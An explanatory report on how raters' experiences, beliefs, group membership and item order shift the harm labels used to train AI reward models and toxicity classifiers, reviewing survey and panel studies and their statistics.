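# Rater distortion in harm and safety labels used to train AI

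## How a person's harm rating becomes training data for an AI model

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters here and annotators in many papers, to judge which of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and they train later versions of the chatbot on those judgments. An item is the prompt, response, whole conversation or social media comment that a rater judges. Harmlessness data is a large collection of such judgments, made by people or AI models, that developers use to train and test models.

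Raters often disagree about the same item. Researchers have looked for the reasons in raters' lives (harassment, trauma, anxiety, years of reading abusive material, membership of the group that an item insults) and in the task itself, where one item can affect how a rater sees the next. Some of these influences lead raters to give ratings they would not defend, while others may help a rater notice a harm that everyone else on the panel misses. Training uses the label without the reasons behind it, so it treats both kinds of rating the same way.

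### From a click to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

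Suppose a user writes that a former partner keeps sending messages, and asks how to make it stop. The chatbot produces two responses. Response A advises the user to save the messages, not to answer, and to contact a support service. Response B suggests sending one friendly reply to ease the tension. A rater, Ruth, reads both and clicks A as the less harmful. Her click produces one row of data containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

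In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this procedure at the AI company Anthropic, but asked for the worse reply instead of the better one. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and at each turn picked the more harmful of two, so the other counted as better. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so finding one reply appalling counted the same as finding it somewhat worse. When the researchers vetted the workforce, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. At that concentration, one person's judgments can make up several percent of the reward model's training data.

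To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to clicks. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. If responses A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so a = 2 and b = 1 give the same 73% chance that a rater prefers A as scores of 12 and 11. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded clicks as well as possible. If 100 raters judge Ruth's pair and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.0. If ten of those 73 had chosen B instead, the gap would be 0.53, so switching a tenth of the panel's votes would roughly halve the advantage that the reward model gives to A.

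*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure. Its score reflects whatever features of the responses the raters used to make their choices. Bai and colleagues checked how well their reward models' predicted probabilities matched the workers' actual choices. The match was very good for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Because this test measures agreement with the workers, a reward model that reproduces a quirk common to all its raters passes as easily as one that tracks real harm.

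In the last step, the chatbot generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ruth sees none of these responses, and her click affects them only through the scores.

### Label formats and AI feedback

Ruth's choice between two responses is a pairwise label. A rater can also judge a single item, either by answering yes or no to whether it is harmful or by rating it on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Some interfaces combine these formats. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, which developers reduce to a simple choice between the two before training. Developers can also turn scale ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

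An AI model can do any of these tasks, and developers call its labels AI feedback when they train on them in place of human ratings. In a yes/no prompt from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an AI judge has to consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care, and then reply yes or no.

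Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the pairwise format. They had a model produce two responses to each of a set of harmful prompts, then asked an AI model which response was better according to a written principle, such as one against helping with illegal acts. The AI model's answers replaced the human harmlessness labels. As before, the researchers then trained a reward model on the choices and trained the chatbot against it. People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, wrote the ten or so principles and judged the finished chatbots.

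Leading laboratories still use preference data in training; Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text used during reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and of one AI preference at under a cent, but says companies still regard human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise (scatter in no particular direction) and low in bias (error that pushes the same way each time), while AI data is the reverse. The rule comes from practical experience, and the evidence on raters' histories tests the claim that human data is low in bias. If exposure to abuse or a shared background moves many raters in the same direction, human data is biased too.

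### What goes into one rating

A simple sum separates the influences on a rating:

rating = harm of the item + threshold shift + content-specific shift + effect of what the rater saw before + noise

Ruth scores response B by itself, from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely harmful. A large panel of raters gives it 40 on average, which can serve as a measure of the item's harm. Ruth scores nearly everything about 5 points higher than other people do. This is her threshold shift, a tendency to rate all items as more harmful or all as less harmful. A former partner stalked her years ago, and she adds another 20 points when a response advises contacting a stalker. This is a content-specific shift because it affects only some kinds of item. She had just read instructions for making a nerve agent, which made the bad relationship advice seem mild by comparison and lowered her score by 8 points.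 The remaining 2 points follow no pattern and might have been subtracted on another day. Her rating is 40 + 5 + 20 − 8 + 2 = 59.

On a yes/no question with a cutoff of 50, response B is labeled safe by the panel's average and harmful by Ruth's rating. Her content-specific shift alone would have changed the label, but her threshold shift alone would not have, because 45 is still below the cutoff.

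A pairwise comparison cancels some of these terms but not others. Suppose Ruth compares response B with a curt refusal to help, which the panel scores at 50. Her 5 extra points and the 8 points she took off because of the nerve agent apply to both responses, so they don't affect her choice. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same property, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability of each choice. The 20 points apply only to response B. The panel rates B as less harmful than the refusal, 40 against 50, but Ruth rates it as more harmful, 59 against 47, and chooses the refusal. Pairwise labels thus keep threshold shifts out of the training data, but not content-specific shifts. Threshold shifts get back in when developers build pairs from scale ratings by different people, because a strict rater's score for one response is then compared with a lenient rater's score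 for the other.

A researcher can estimate these terms only by comparison. Comparing Ruth's average rating over many items with other raters' averages for the same items gives her threshold shift. Any further difference on items about stalking gives her content-specific shift. The researcher has to vary the order of items to find the effect of earlier ones, and ask the same question twice to find the noise. Lambert notes that preferences can drift while a person labels many examples in a row, although the standard training method assumes that each label is independent of the last.

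There is no independent measurement of the item's harm. In Ruth's case, the figure of 40 was a panel's average, so it would include any shift shared by the entire panel, and the shift would be undetectable. A panel of people with Ruth's history would have rated response B near 60 and found nothing unusual in her rating apart from the strictness and the nerve agent.

### Agreement statistics and odds ratios

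Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Since raters agree on some items by luck, researchers often prefer Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha can also be used with many raters, rating scales and missing labels. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers on roughly 320 comparisons. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half of them, so kappa is only about 0.26.

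A low agreement score doesn't show which term in the sum made the raters disagree, and a high one can mislead too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. On the question about violence, the models reached a high alpha of 0.758, but the answer options did not work as an ordered scale from less to more.

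The odds of a "harmful" label are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance to 67% but a 5% chance only to about 9.5%, so readers need the starting rate to judge how much a given ratio changes the labels.

Statisticians add the terms of the sum above as logarithms of odds (log-odds), which can take any value, whereas points on a scale stop at 0 and 100. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied such a model to human raters of online comments. The log-odds that a rater picks one answer option over the option just below it equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the rater's "severity", minus the difficulty of that step. Confusingly, a severe rater in this literature is one who flags less,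 so severity is the threshold shift with its sign reversed. A threshold shift of 0.69 in log-odds corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.

Researchers have extended the model to the other terms. Sachdeva and Boudol added an adjustment for each combination of rater and target group, which amounts to a content-specific shift. They also asked the AI models the ten questions in reverse order and compared the resulting thresholds with those from the original order. For one model, GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal divided the odds of moving one step toward the hateful end by 1.84. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) studied human participants and fitted a separate model for each of eight social groups, using the items that mentioned that group. This gave each participant eight scores for the tendency to see hate, one per group, without assuming that any label was correct.

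### How large, and which are errors

Evidence about raters has to settle two things: how large each term is, and which of the terms are errors.

Research on professional judgment offers a comparison for the size of these distortions. In *Noise*, written with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe criminal judges whose average sentence was seven years, while the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They divide such variation into level noise (one judge is generally tougher than another), pattern noise (the judges rank the cases differently) and occasion noise (the same judge varies from day to day). Level noise corresponds to threshold shifts, pattern noise to content-specific shifts, and occasion noise includes order effects. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer doctors, counts occasion noise as part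 of pattern noise and adds the squares of level and pattern noise to get the square of the total. For example, level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8 make a total of 10. According to Sibony and Sunstein, pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) broke down the variance in ratings by AI judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%, and differences in how particular judges treated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated ratings contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average, because averaging over many ratings shrinks it. These percentages do not carry over to human raters, but averaging also reduces noise in human ratings as long as the noise is random.

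Human raters' errors may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two datasets of human feedback and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would flip some verdicts, but a 13-point shift in the mean is hard to attribute to random error. They also question whether ratings always measure a single quantity, because people often have no settled opinion on unfamiliar or value-laden matters and form one when asked, and two raters may mean different things by "harmful".

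A term's size does not show whether it is an error. Sibony and Sunstein treat all variation between judges as unwanted, since a sentence should not depend on which judge hands it down, though they grant that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes. That assumption is open to challenge for harm ratings. A distortion is a shift in a rating caused by something the rater would not, on reflection, accept as a reason for it. A standpoint is a social position or experience that lets a rater notice harm, or its absence, where others miss it. Signal detection theory helps with part of this distinction by separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes".

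Ruth's 8 points for the nerve agent are a distortion by this definition, because she would not defend scoring relationship advice by what came before it. Her 20 points may or may not be a distortion, and the data show a 59 either way. She may know from experience that one friendly reply can restart months of messages, which is information about the harm of response B that the panel lacked. Or the user in the prompt may have mentioned her former partner's name, and she raised her harm rating because reading it upset her.

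## Large surveys of raters' experiences and attitudes

A developer who sees Ruth's 59 cannot know that a former partner stalked her. To learn whether such histories affect ratings, researchers can ask raters about their lives and compare the ratings of people who answer differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) did this in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* with 17,280 adults in the United States, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

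### Targets and witnesses of toxic comments

Each participant read 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 that the researchers had collected from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. The researchers used an existing toxicity classifier to fill the pool with comments that tend to divide people. Participants rated how toxic they personally found each comment, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". In a pilot, the researchers had asked people what they look for in an "offensive", a "hateful" or a "toxic" post, and chose "toxic" because people understood it most broadly. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

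The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a flag. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a flag change with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. The 29% of participants who said they had been the target of toxic comments had 1.483 times the odds of flagging a comment. The 77% who said they had witnessed toxic comments had 0.780 times the odds.

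Suppose people without the experience in question flag 30% of comments. Their odds of flagging a comment are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. Multiplying by 1.483 gives odds of 0.636, or a 39% chance of a flag. Multiplying by 0.780 instead gives odds of 0.334, or a 25% chance. The same calculation gives the last column below for other characteristics in the regression.

| Characteristic | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Chance of a flag if the comparison group's is 30% |
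|---|---|---|---|
| Religion "very important" | Religion "not important" | 1.840 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41% |
| Target of toxic comments | Not a target | 1.483 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school only | 1.365 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.238 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.126 | 33% |
| Witness of toxic comments | Not a witness | 0.780 | 25% |

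Many people are both targets and witnesses. The regression has no separate term for having both experiences, so the combined ratio is the product of the two, 1.157. Someone with both would flag about 33% of comments, only slightly more than someone with neither.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathize with the people a comment might hurt, while witnesses compare it with worse things they have seen and don't flag it. For witnesses, the wording of the question allows another explanation. After rating their 20 comments, participants said whether they had ever seen similar comments on the sites they use. People who found the comments ordinary would be more likely to say yes than people who found them shocking, so witnesses would look lenient even if seeing abuse had changed nobody's sensitivity. Chance could have the same effect, because a participant who happened to get 20 unusually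 vicious comments would flag more of them and be less likely to have seen anything similar.

The question about being a target also referred to comments like those in the survey, and someone who had just marked a dozen comments as attacks might more easily remember receiving one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that rating the comments may have influenced the answers to both questions.

The odds ratios also average over every kind of comment. If one item in 20 concerned stalking, Ruth's extra 20 points on that item would raise her average by only one point and look like a slight threshold shift. Participants who found a comment at least slightly toxic also labeled the kind of toxicity. In separate regressions on these labels, targets had 1.592 times the odds of choosing "threat", 1.252 times the odds for "insult", and 1.156 times the odds for "identity attack" (an attack on people for the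 group they belong to). Having been a target may therefore matter most for threats, although these figures measure which labels people chose for a toxic comment, not how toxic they found it.

### Experience of online toxicity and prompts to chatbots

Social media comments differ from the items that raters of AI systems see. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used prompts that a person might send to a chatbot. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to plainly dangerous, and selected 150 prompts, favoring the middle of the range. Then 100 people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 to 100. The raters were asked to imagine that the chatbot would answer helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

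Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, as did heavy users of social media. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Together, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or about 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between traits. For instance, liberals and conservatives differed more among raters with experience of online toxicity.

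Li and colleagues point out that their design keeps these shares low. A rater's traits are the same for all 150 prompts, so traits alone can explain why one person's average is higher than another's but not why one prompt gets a 10 and another a 90. Most of the variance lies between prompts because the researchers chose prompts that differ widely in harm. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variance.

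If differences between raters' averages made up a tenth of all the variance, traits could explain at most 10% of it, and 2.3% would be nearly a quarter of that maximum.

The small number of raters, however, could make traits appear to explain more than they do. In a sample of 100 people, 13 traits unrelated to harm ratings would by chance explain about 13% of the differences between raters' averages, which in this example is 1.3% of all the variance. The model with combinations used 24 terms, which would by chance explain about 2.4%, and more because the method picked those terms from a longer list. The regressions on traits also included a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each rater. They treated a person's 150 ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of that person's traits, which makes a chance association look more certain than it is.

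The researchers also tested for content-specific shifts, in which a rater's traits change the weight they give to particular features of a prompt. They list 21 significant combinations of trait and feature, all with small effects. Race and political affiliation, for example, were related to how strongly a rater reacted to harm to children. Experience of online toxicity appears in none of the combinations. Its effect in this data looks like a small threshold shift, though 100 raters may be too few to detect anything subtler.

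### Why exposure lowers ratings in one survey and raises them in the other

In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who had witnessed toxic comments flagged comments less often, while in Li and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of toxicity gave higher harm ratings. Kumar and colleagues asked separate yes/no questions about seeing and receiving toxic comments. Li and colleagues used one graded measure of experience with online toxicity, and a person could score high on it for either reason. If the high scores came mostly from people who had received abuse, Li and colleagues' result agrees with the odds ratio of 1.483 for targets in Kumar and colleagues' survey.

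Li and colleagues also asked their demographic questions at a different point, in a qualifying task before anyone saw a prompt, so the ratings could not have influenced the answers. That makes their result easier to interpret, despite the much smaller sample. The 0.780 figure for witnesses is less secure, and on its own it is weak evidence that seeing abuse makes people less sensitive to it.

Differences in the material may also have played a part. Someone who has read thousands of insults may find another one mild, but may recognize more quickly than other people how a stranger could misuse a home address. The effects of other traits reversed or disappeared between the two surveys. An advanced degree raised the odds of flagging a comment, but more education was associated with lower harm ratings for prompts. Religion had one of the largest effects on ratings of comments but no significant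 effect of its own on ratings of prompts. A trait's effect in one rating task is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another.

### Racist beliefs, politics and the kind of content

Political differences in ratings depend even more on what people are rating. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearwords but no slurs, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five were hostile to Black people without swearing. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including one that measured racist beliefs using statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities.

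Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (correlation −0.513), as did conservatives (−0.374). Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.451). The direction reversed for other posts, which a generally higher or lower threshold for offense could not produce. Raters with stronger racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.089), and conservatives rated the swearing as more offensive (0.171).

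Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance in raters' scores for the anti-Black posts (the square of the −0.513 correlation), compared with 2.3% for all traits together in the survey of chatbot prompts. Much of the gap comes from the method. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the five posts, which removed the differences between posts before the correlation was calculated. Their questionnaire was also close in content to the posts. One post played down the importance of anti-Black racism, and a rater who agrees with that has little reason to find it offensive, so the correlation partly measures agreement with the posts.

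A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was more like ordinary data collection. Raters who held racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, though the association was modest. Conservative raters tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

The opposite seems to hold for misogyny. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers whether tweets mentioning one of seven public figures were hate speech. The researchers were looking for hatred of women. Left-leaning workers marked 28.9% of their tweets as hate speech, and right-leaning workers marked 41.5%. The researchers had also labeled the 140 tweets, with a legal expert on discrimination settling the final labels, and had judged 50 of them hateful. Left-leaning workers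 agreed with those labels on 70.3% of tweets, and right-leaning workers on 62.6%.

Agreement is a crude measure here, because a worker who never marked anything would have agreed with the experts on 64% of the tweets. Assuming that both groups saw roughly the same mix of tweets, the published percentages imply that left-leaning workers marked as hate speech about 49% of the tweets that the experts considered misogynistic and 18% of the rest, while right-leaning workers marked about 56% and 34%. The groups differed mostly on the tweets that the experts had not marked, where right-leaning workers saw hate speech nearly twice as often.

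Seen this way, the findings on race and misogyny conflict less than they first appear to. Conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues were also stricter about swearing, and some right-leaning workers may have marked tweets because of crude language. Hettiachchi and colleagues found another possible reason for marking tweets in "benevolent sexism", the belief that women have special virtues and need protection. Workers who held this belief more strongly marked more tweets (a correlation of 0.477), while open hostility to women was only weakly correlated with marking (0.132). Carelessness may also have contributed, since workers who scored low on conscientiousness marked more tweets and agreed less with the experts.

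The answer options affected ratings more than workers' politics did. In the second half of the task, workers rated another set of tweets and could choose "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, with examples of each. The share of tweets they marked as some kind of hate speech rose from 36% to 59%, while the gap between left and right in the first half was about 13 points.

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, conservatives and liberals had almost the same odds of flagging a comment (odds ratio 1.024). Because the survey used mixed material, this average could hide differences if political leaning raises ratings for some content and lowers them for other content. Developers therefore can't use it to determine whether conservatives and liberals would agree about racist posts.

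### Which characteristics hold up in a reanalysis

A regression with many rater traits can produce associations that do not replicate. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, checked for this by reanalyzing four datasets of ratings for offensive, toxic or hateful language, including part of the data from Kumar and colleagues. They gave every rater and every item its own baseline, so that the habits of a few prolific raters would not be mistaken for the effect of a trait. Their method also pulled small or uncertain effects toward zero, and they called an effect "surviving" if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

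In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic survived by itself. In a third, which had raters from many countries, the researchers randomly split the raters into halves and analyzed each half. Only one characteristic, a score for how much a person values protecting others from harm, survived in both halves. Roughly 40% of the surviving effects in this dataset combined a rater characteristic with a feature of the text. For example, women gave higher ratings to items with slurs about prostitution. These combinations are content-specific shifts, but they also call for caution because only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves.

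The researchers drew three subsets from Kumar and colleagues' data, each with different raters and comments. Two characteristics remained in all three: whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether the rater thought a site should remove it. Both are opinions about the comment itself and come close to restating the toxicity rating. Having been a target did not remain on its own in more than one subset. It mattered only in combination with the rater's view of how technology affects people's lives.

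This result weakens confidence in the odds ratio of 1.483 but does not refute it. The three subsets together held about 16% of the data, and Maurer and colleagues warn that some effects may have disappeared because there was too little data. Controlling for opinions about removal is also a problem, because if being a target leads people to see a comment as more toxic, it probably leads them to want it removed too. Comparing targets with non-targets who are equally keen to remove a comment then hides most of the effect the researchers want to find.

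The reanalysis does support the narrower conclusion that broad categories such as age or gender are weak predictors of how a particular person will rate a particular item. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that adjusting a classifier to each person helped much more than adjusting it to each demographic group.

### Cause, self-selection and error

All of these studies compare people who already differ, rather than following the same raters from before an experience to after it. Harassment may make people stricter. But some people see hostility more readily than others, and they would both rate comments as more toxic and count more of the messages they have received as attacks. People who report whether they have been a target are also rating harm, in their own past. Both answers could also have a third cause, such as arguing about politics online. People who do this receive more abuse and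 may hold firmer views about what counts as abuse.

The samples include only people who were willing to take part. Kumar and colleagues warned workers that the comments might hurt them or bring back bad experiences, as research ethics required, and anyone could choose a different task. The people most affected by harassment were probably the most likely to leave. If they would also have given the highest ratings, the survey underestimates the effect of having been a target of harassment. Conflicts with personal values can also lead people to leave. One of nine workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed reported signing out of tasks for this reason.

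Even proving what causes a shift in ratings would not show whether the shift is an error. An odds ratio of 1.483 for targets relative to everyone else is equivalent to 0.674 for everyone else relative to targets, and the regression does not show which group has shifted. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ raters may recognize abusive language that others miss, which would make their higher ratings better informed. They offer no similar explanation for religious raters, whose ratings are higher still, although the statistical evidence is of the same kind.

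It is harder to decide whether racist beliefs distort ratings. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes earlier research in which people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech. They may sincerely accept that reason after reflection, in which case their low ratings would not be distortions, even though many others would call them wrong.

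Researchers need to know why a rater chose a label to tell whether it reflects a distortion or a standpoint, and questionnaires about traits don't collect that information. Interviews by Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that both occur. One worker regarded personal experience as part of what the client was paying for. Another admitted that on some days they might answer "not hate speech" out of annoyance at "how sensitive the whole world is".

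## Comparisons of rater groups judging the same content

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, each person saw 20 comments out of more than 100,000, so targets of harassment and other people mostly rated different comments. Differences between comments can then look like differences between people. Maurer and colleagues found an example in a hate speech dataset. Hindu raters appeared to react unusually to comments full of slang and misspellings, but by coincidence more Hindu raters had received such comments.

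A researcher can avoid this problem by giving every group the same items and comparing the ratings item by item. Suppose 20 women and 20 men rate response B, the advice to send a former partner one friendly reply. The harm of the response is the same for both groups, so it drops out when the researcher subtracts the men's average from the women's:

gap on one item = gap in threshold shifts + gap in content-specific shifts + remaining noise

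Researchers can separate the two kinds of shift for groups as they do for a single rater, and rater-severity models do this for racial groups. The subtraction doesn't remove other differences between the groups. For example, if the women are also younger than the men, the gap reflects both gender and age.

### Crowd and expert verdicts on chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to chatbot safety, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 people in the United States each rated the chatbot's last answer in all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in every combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, so that age and ethnicity would not be correlated. They dropped 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most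 rating tasks collect three to five. In a second set of 990 conversations, 173 people in the United States and India each rated only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". About 33% of ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

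In-house safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. The majority rule may account for part of the gap, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters found unsafe still counts as safe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may notice violations that mean little to ordinary users, such as a chatbot promoting a brand.

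### Gender, ethnicity and age

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed both sets together, with 252 raters. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 (70%) marked this as unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching. They picked this example from 350 conversations, and chance alone could produce a gap this wide in a few of them, though it would be no more likely to do so in the one about lynching than in any other.

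Black and White raters differed little on average across all conversations. Younger raters marked more conversations as unsafe than older ones. The gap between women and men depended on ethnicity. If a typical man from each ethnic group had a 30% chance of marking a given conversation as unsafe, the model's central estimates would give a typical White woman a 39% chance, a South Asian woman 57% and an East Asian woman 15%. These estimates are rough. The sample had only 24 East Asian raters in total, and the margin of error for South Asian raters allows for the same gender gap as among White raters.

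Averages over a broad group can hide opposite patterns within it. In the hate speech dataset that Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. In the chatbot data, however, including such combinations of traits barely improved the model's overall fit. The model explained 60.4% of the variation in ratings with or without them.

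Homan and colleagues also tested whether groups respond differently to more serious harm. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous raters rose from 20% for conversations that experts judged benign to 53% for those they judged extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The Indigenous group had just ten people, and the researchers combined backgrounds as different as Alaska Native and Pacific Islander to protect raters' privacy.

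### Missed harm and amplified harm

Ethnicity and gender also matter when an item is about the rater's own group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared in-group raters, who belong to the group an item is about, with out-group raters, who don't. The items were 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, plus 4,302 made by placing statements inside invented online discussions. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each item from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group. The two panels reached different verdicts on 27.5% of items.

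The researchers call a disagreement "missed harm" when only the in-group finds a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the out-group does. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and it was also frequent in posts about Black people. Missed harm was the more common of the two in posts about Asian people. The two were closer to balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

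Much of the 27.5% disagreement could be chance, because each panel had only three raters. Agreement among the raters was modest (an alpha of 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group), and about 40% of the posts counted as toxic. Given those figures, the beta-binomial, a standard model of panel votes, predicts that two panels drawn from the same population would disagree on roughly 18% to 26% of posts. But chance would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a group difference than the total disagreement is.

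Suvarna and colleagues suggest that heightened sensitivity in the United States toward women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people leads outsiders to overestimate harm to these groups. By the same reasoning, outsiders who are less alert to hostility against Asian people would miss harm to them. The study did not test either idea. The question may also have encouraged high ratings, because outsiders had to guess how a post would affect other people, and someone unsure may prefer to guess too high.

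Outsiders may also misread particular comments. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of US raters judge 25,500 comments from news sites. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five control raters who were neither judged each comment. One commenter wrote sarcastically that a suspect was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters found this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter pointed out that a news story had left out that the killer was Black and the victims White. All five African American raters found this toxic, and none of the control raters did. The control raters may have reacted to the crude wording of the first comment without seeing that it mocked prejudice, and taken the second as a neutral fact. Both comments come from the 100 with the largest rating gaps,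 so they don't show how common such splits are.

The pools' average toxicity ratings were close. LGBTQ raters had 1.045 times the control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating. The odds ratio for African American raters was 1.014, which was indistinguishable from no difference. The gaps were larger for threats, where the odds ratios were 1.40 for African American raters and 1.22 for LGBTQ raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to see insults.

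The pools differed more on single comments than these averages suggest. For about 12% of comments, each specialized pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, with gaps in both directions. Around 71% of those comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' means were equal. Goyal and colleagues did not check how often two halves of the same pool would differ by a point, so some of the 12% is probably noise. But the hiring process may have hidden real differences. Applicants had to score at least 75% on a screening test that had set answers and explained each mistake, which could have taught all three pools the same standard.

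### Models trained on each group's labels

Suvarna and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on three versions of their labels, then measured how often each resulting model matched the in-group verdict on 669 new items.

| Training labels | Agreement with in-group verdicts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

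The model trained on in-group labels scored 0.3 points higher than the one trained on the pooled majority, a difference of two items out of 669. It led the model trained on out-group labels by about 19 items, or just under 3 points, but each percentage has a margin of error of around 3 points. The test also favors the in-group model because it treats in-group verdicts as correct, which assumes that in-group ratings deserve priority, the very point in dispute. Out-group labels still produced 8 points of improvement, compared with 11 for in-group labels. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the in-group on 63.6% of items, while calling every item harmless would have matched on about 60%.

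Goyal and colleagues trained a separate toxicity classifier on each pool's labels and found that the best pool depended on the test. They measured performance by the chance that a classifier scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, this was 79% for the LGBTQ pool's classifier, 75% for the control pool's and 71% for the African American pool's. On news comments the order was reversed, with 91% for the African American pool's classifier, 90% for the control pool's and 87% for the LGBTQ pool's. Other raters had supplied the correct answers for both tests, so a classifier could score well by matching those raters' standards.

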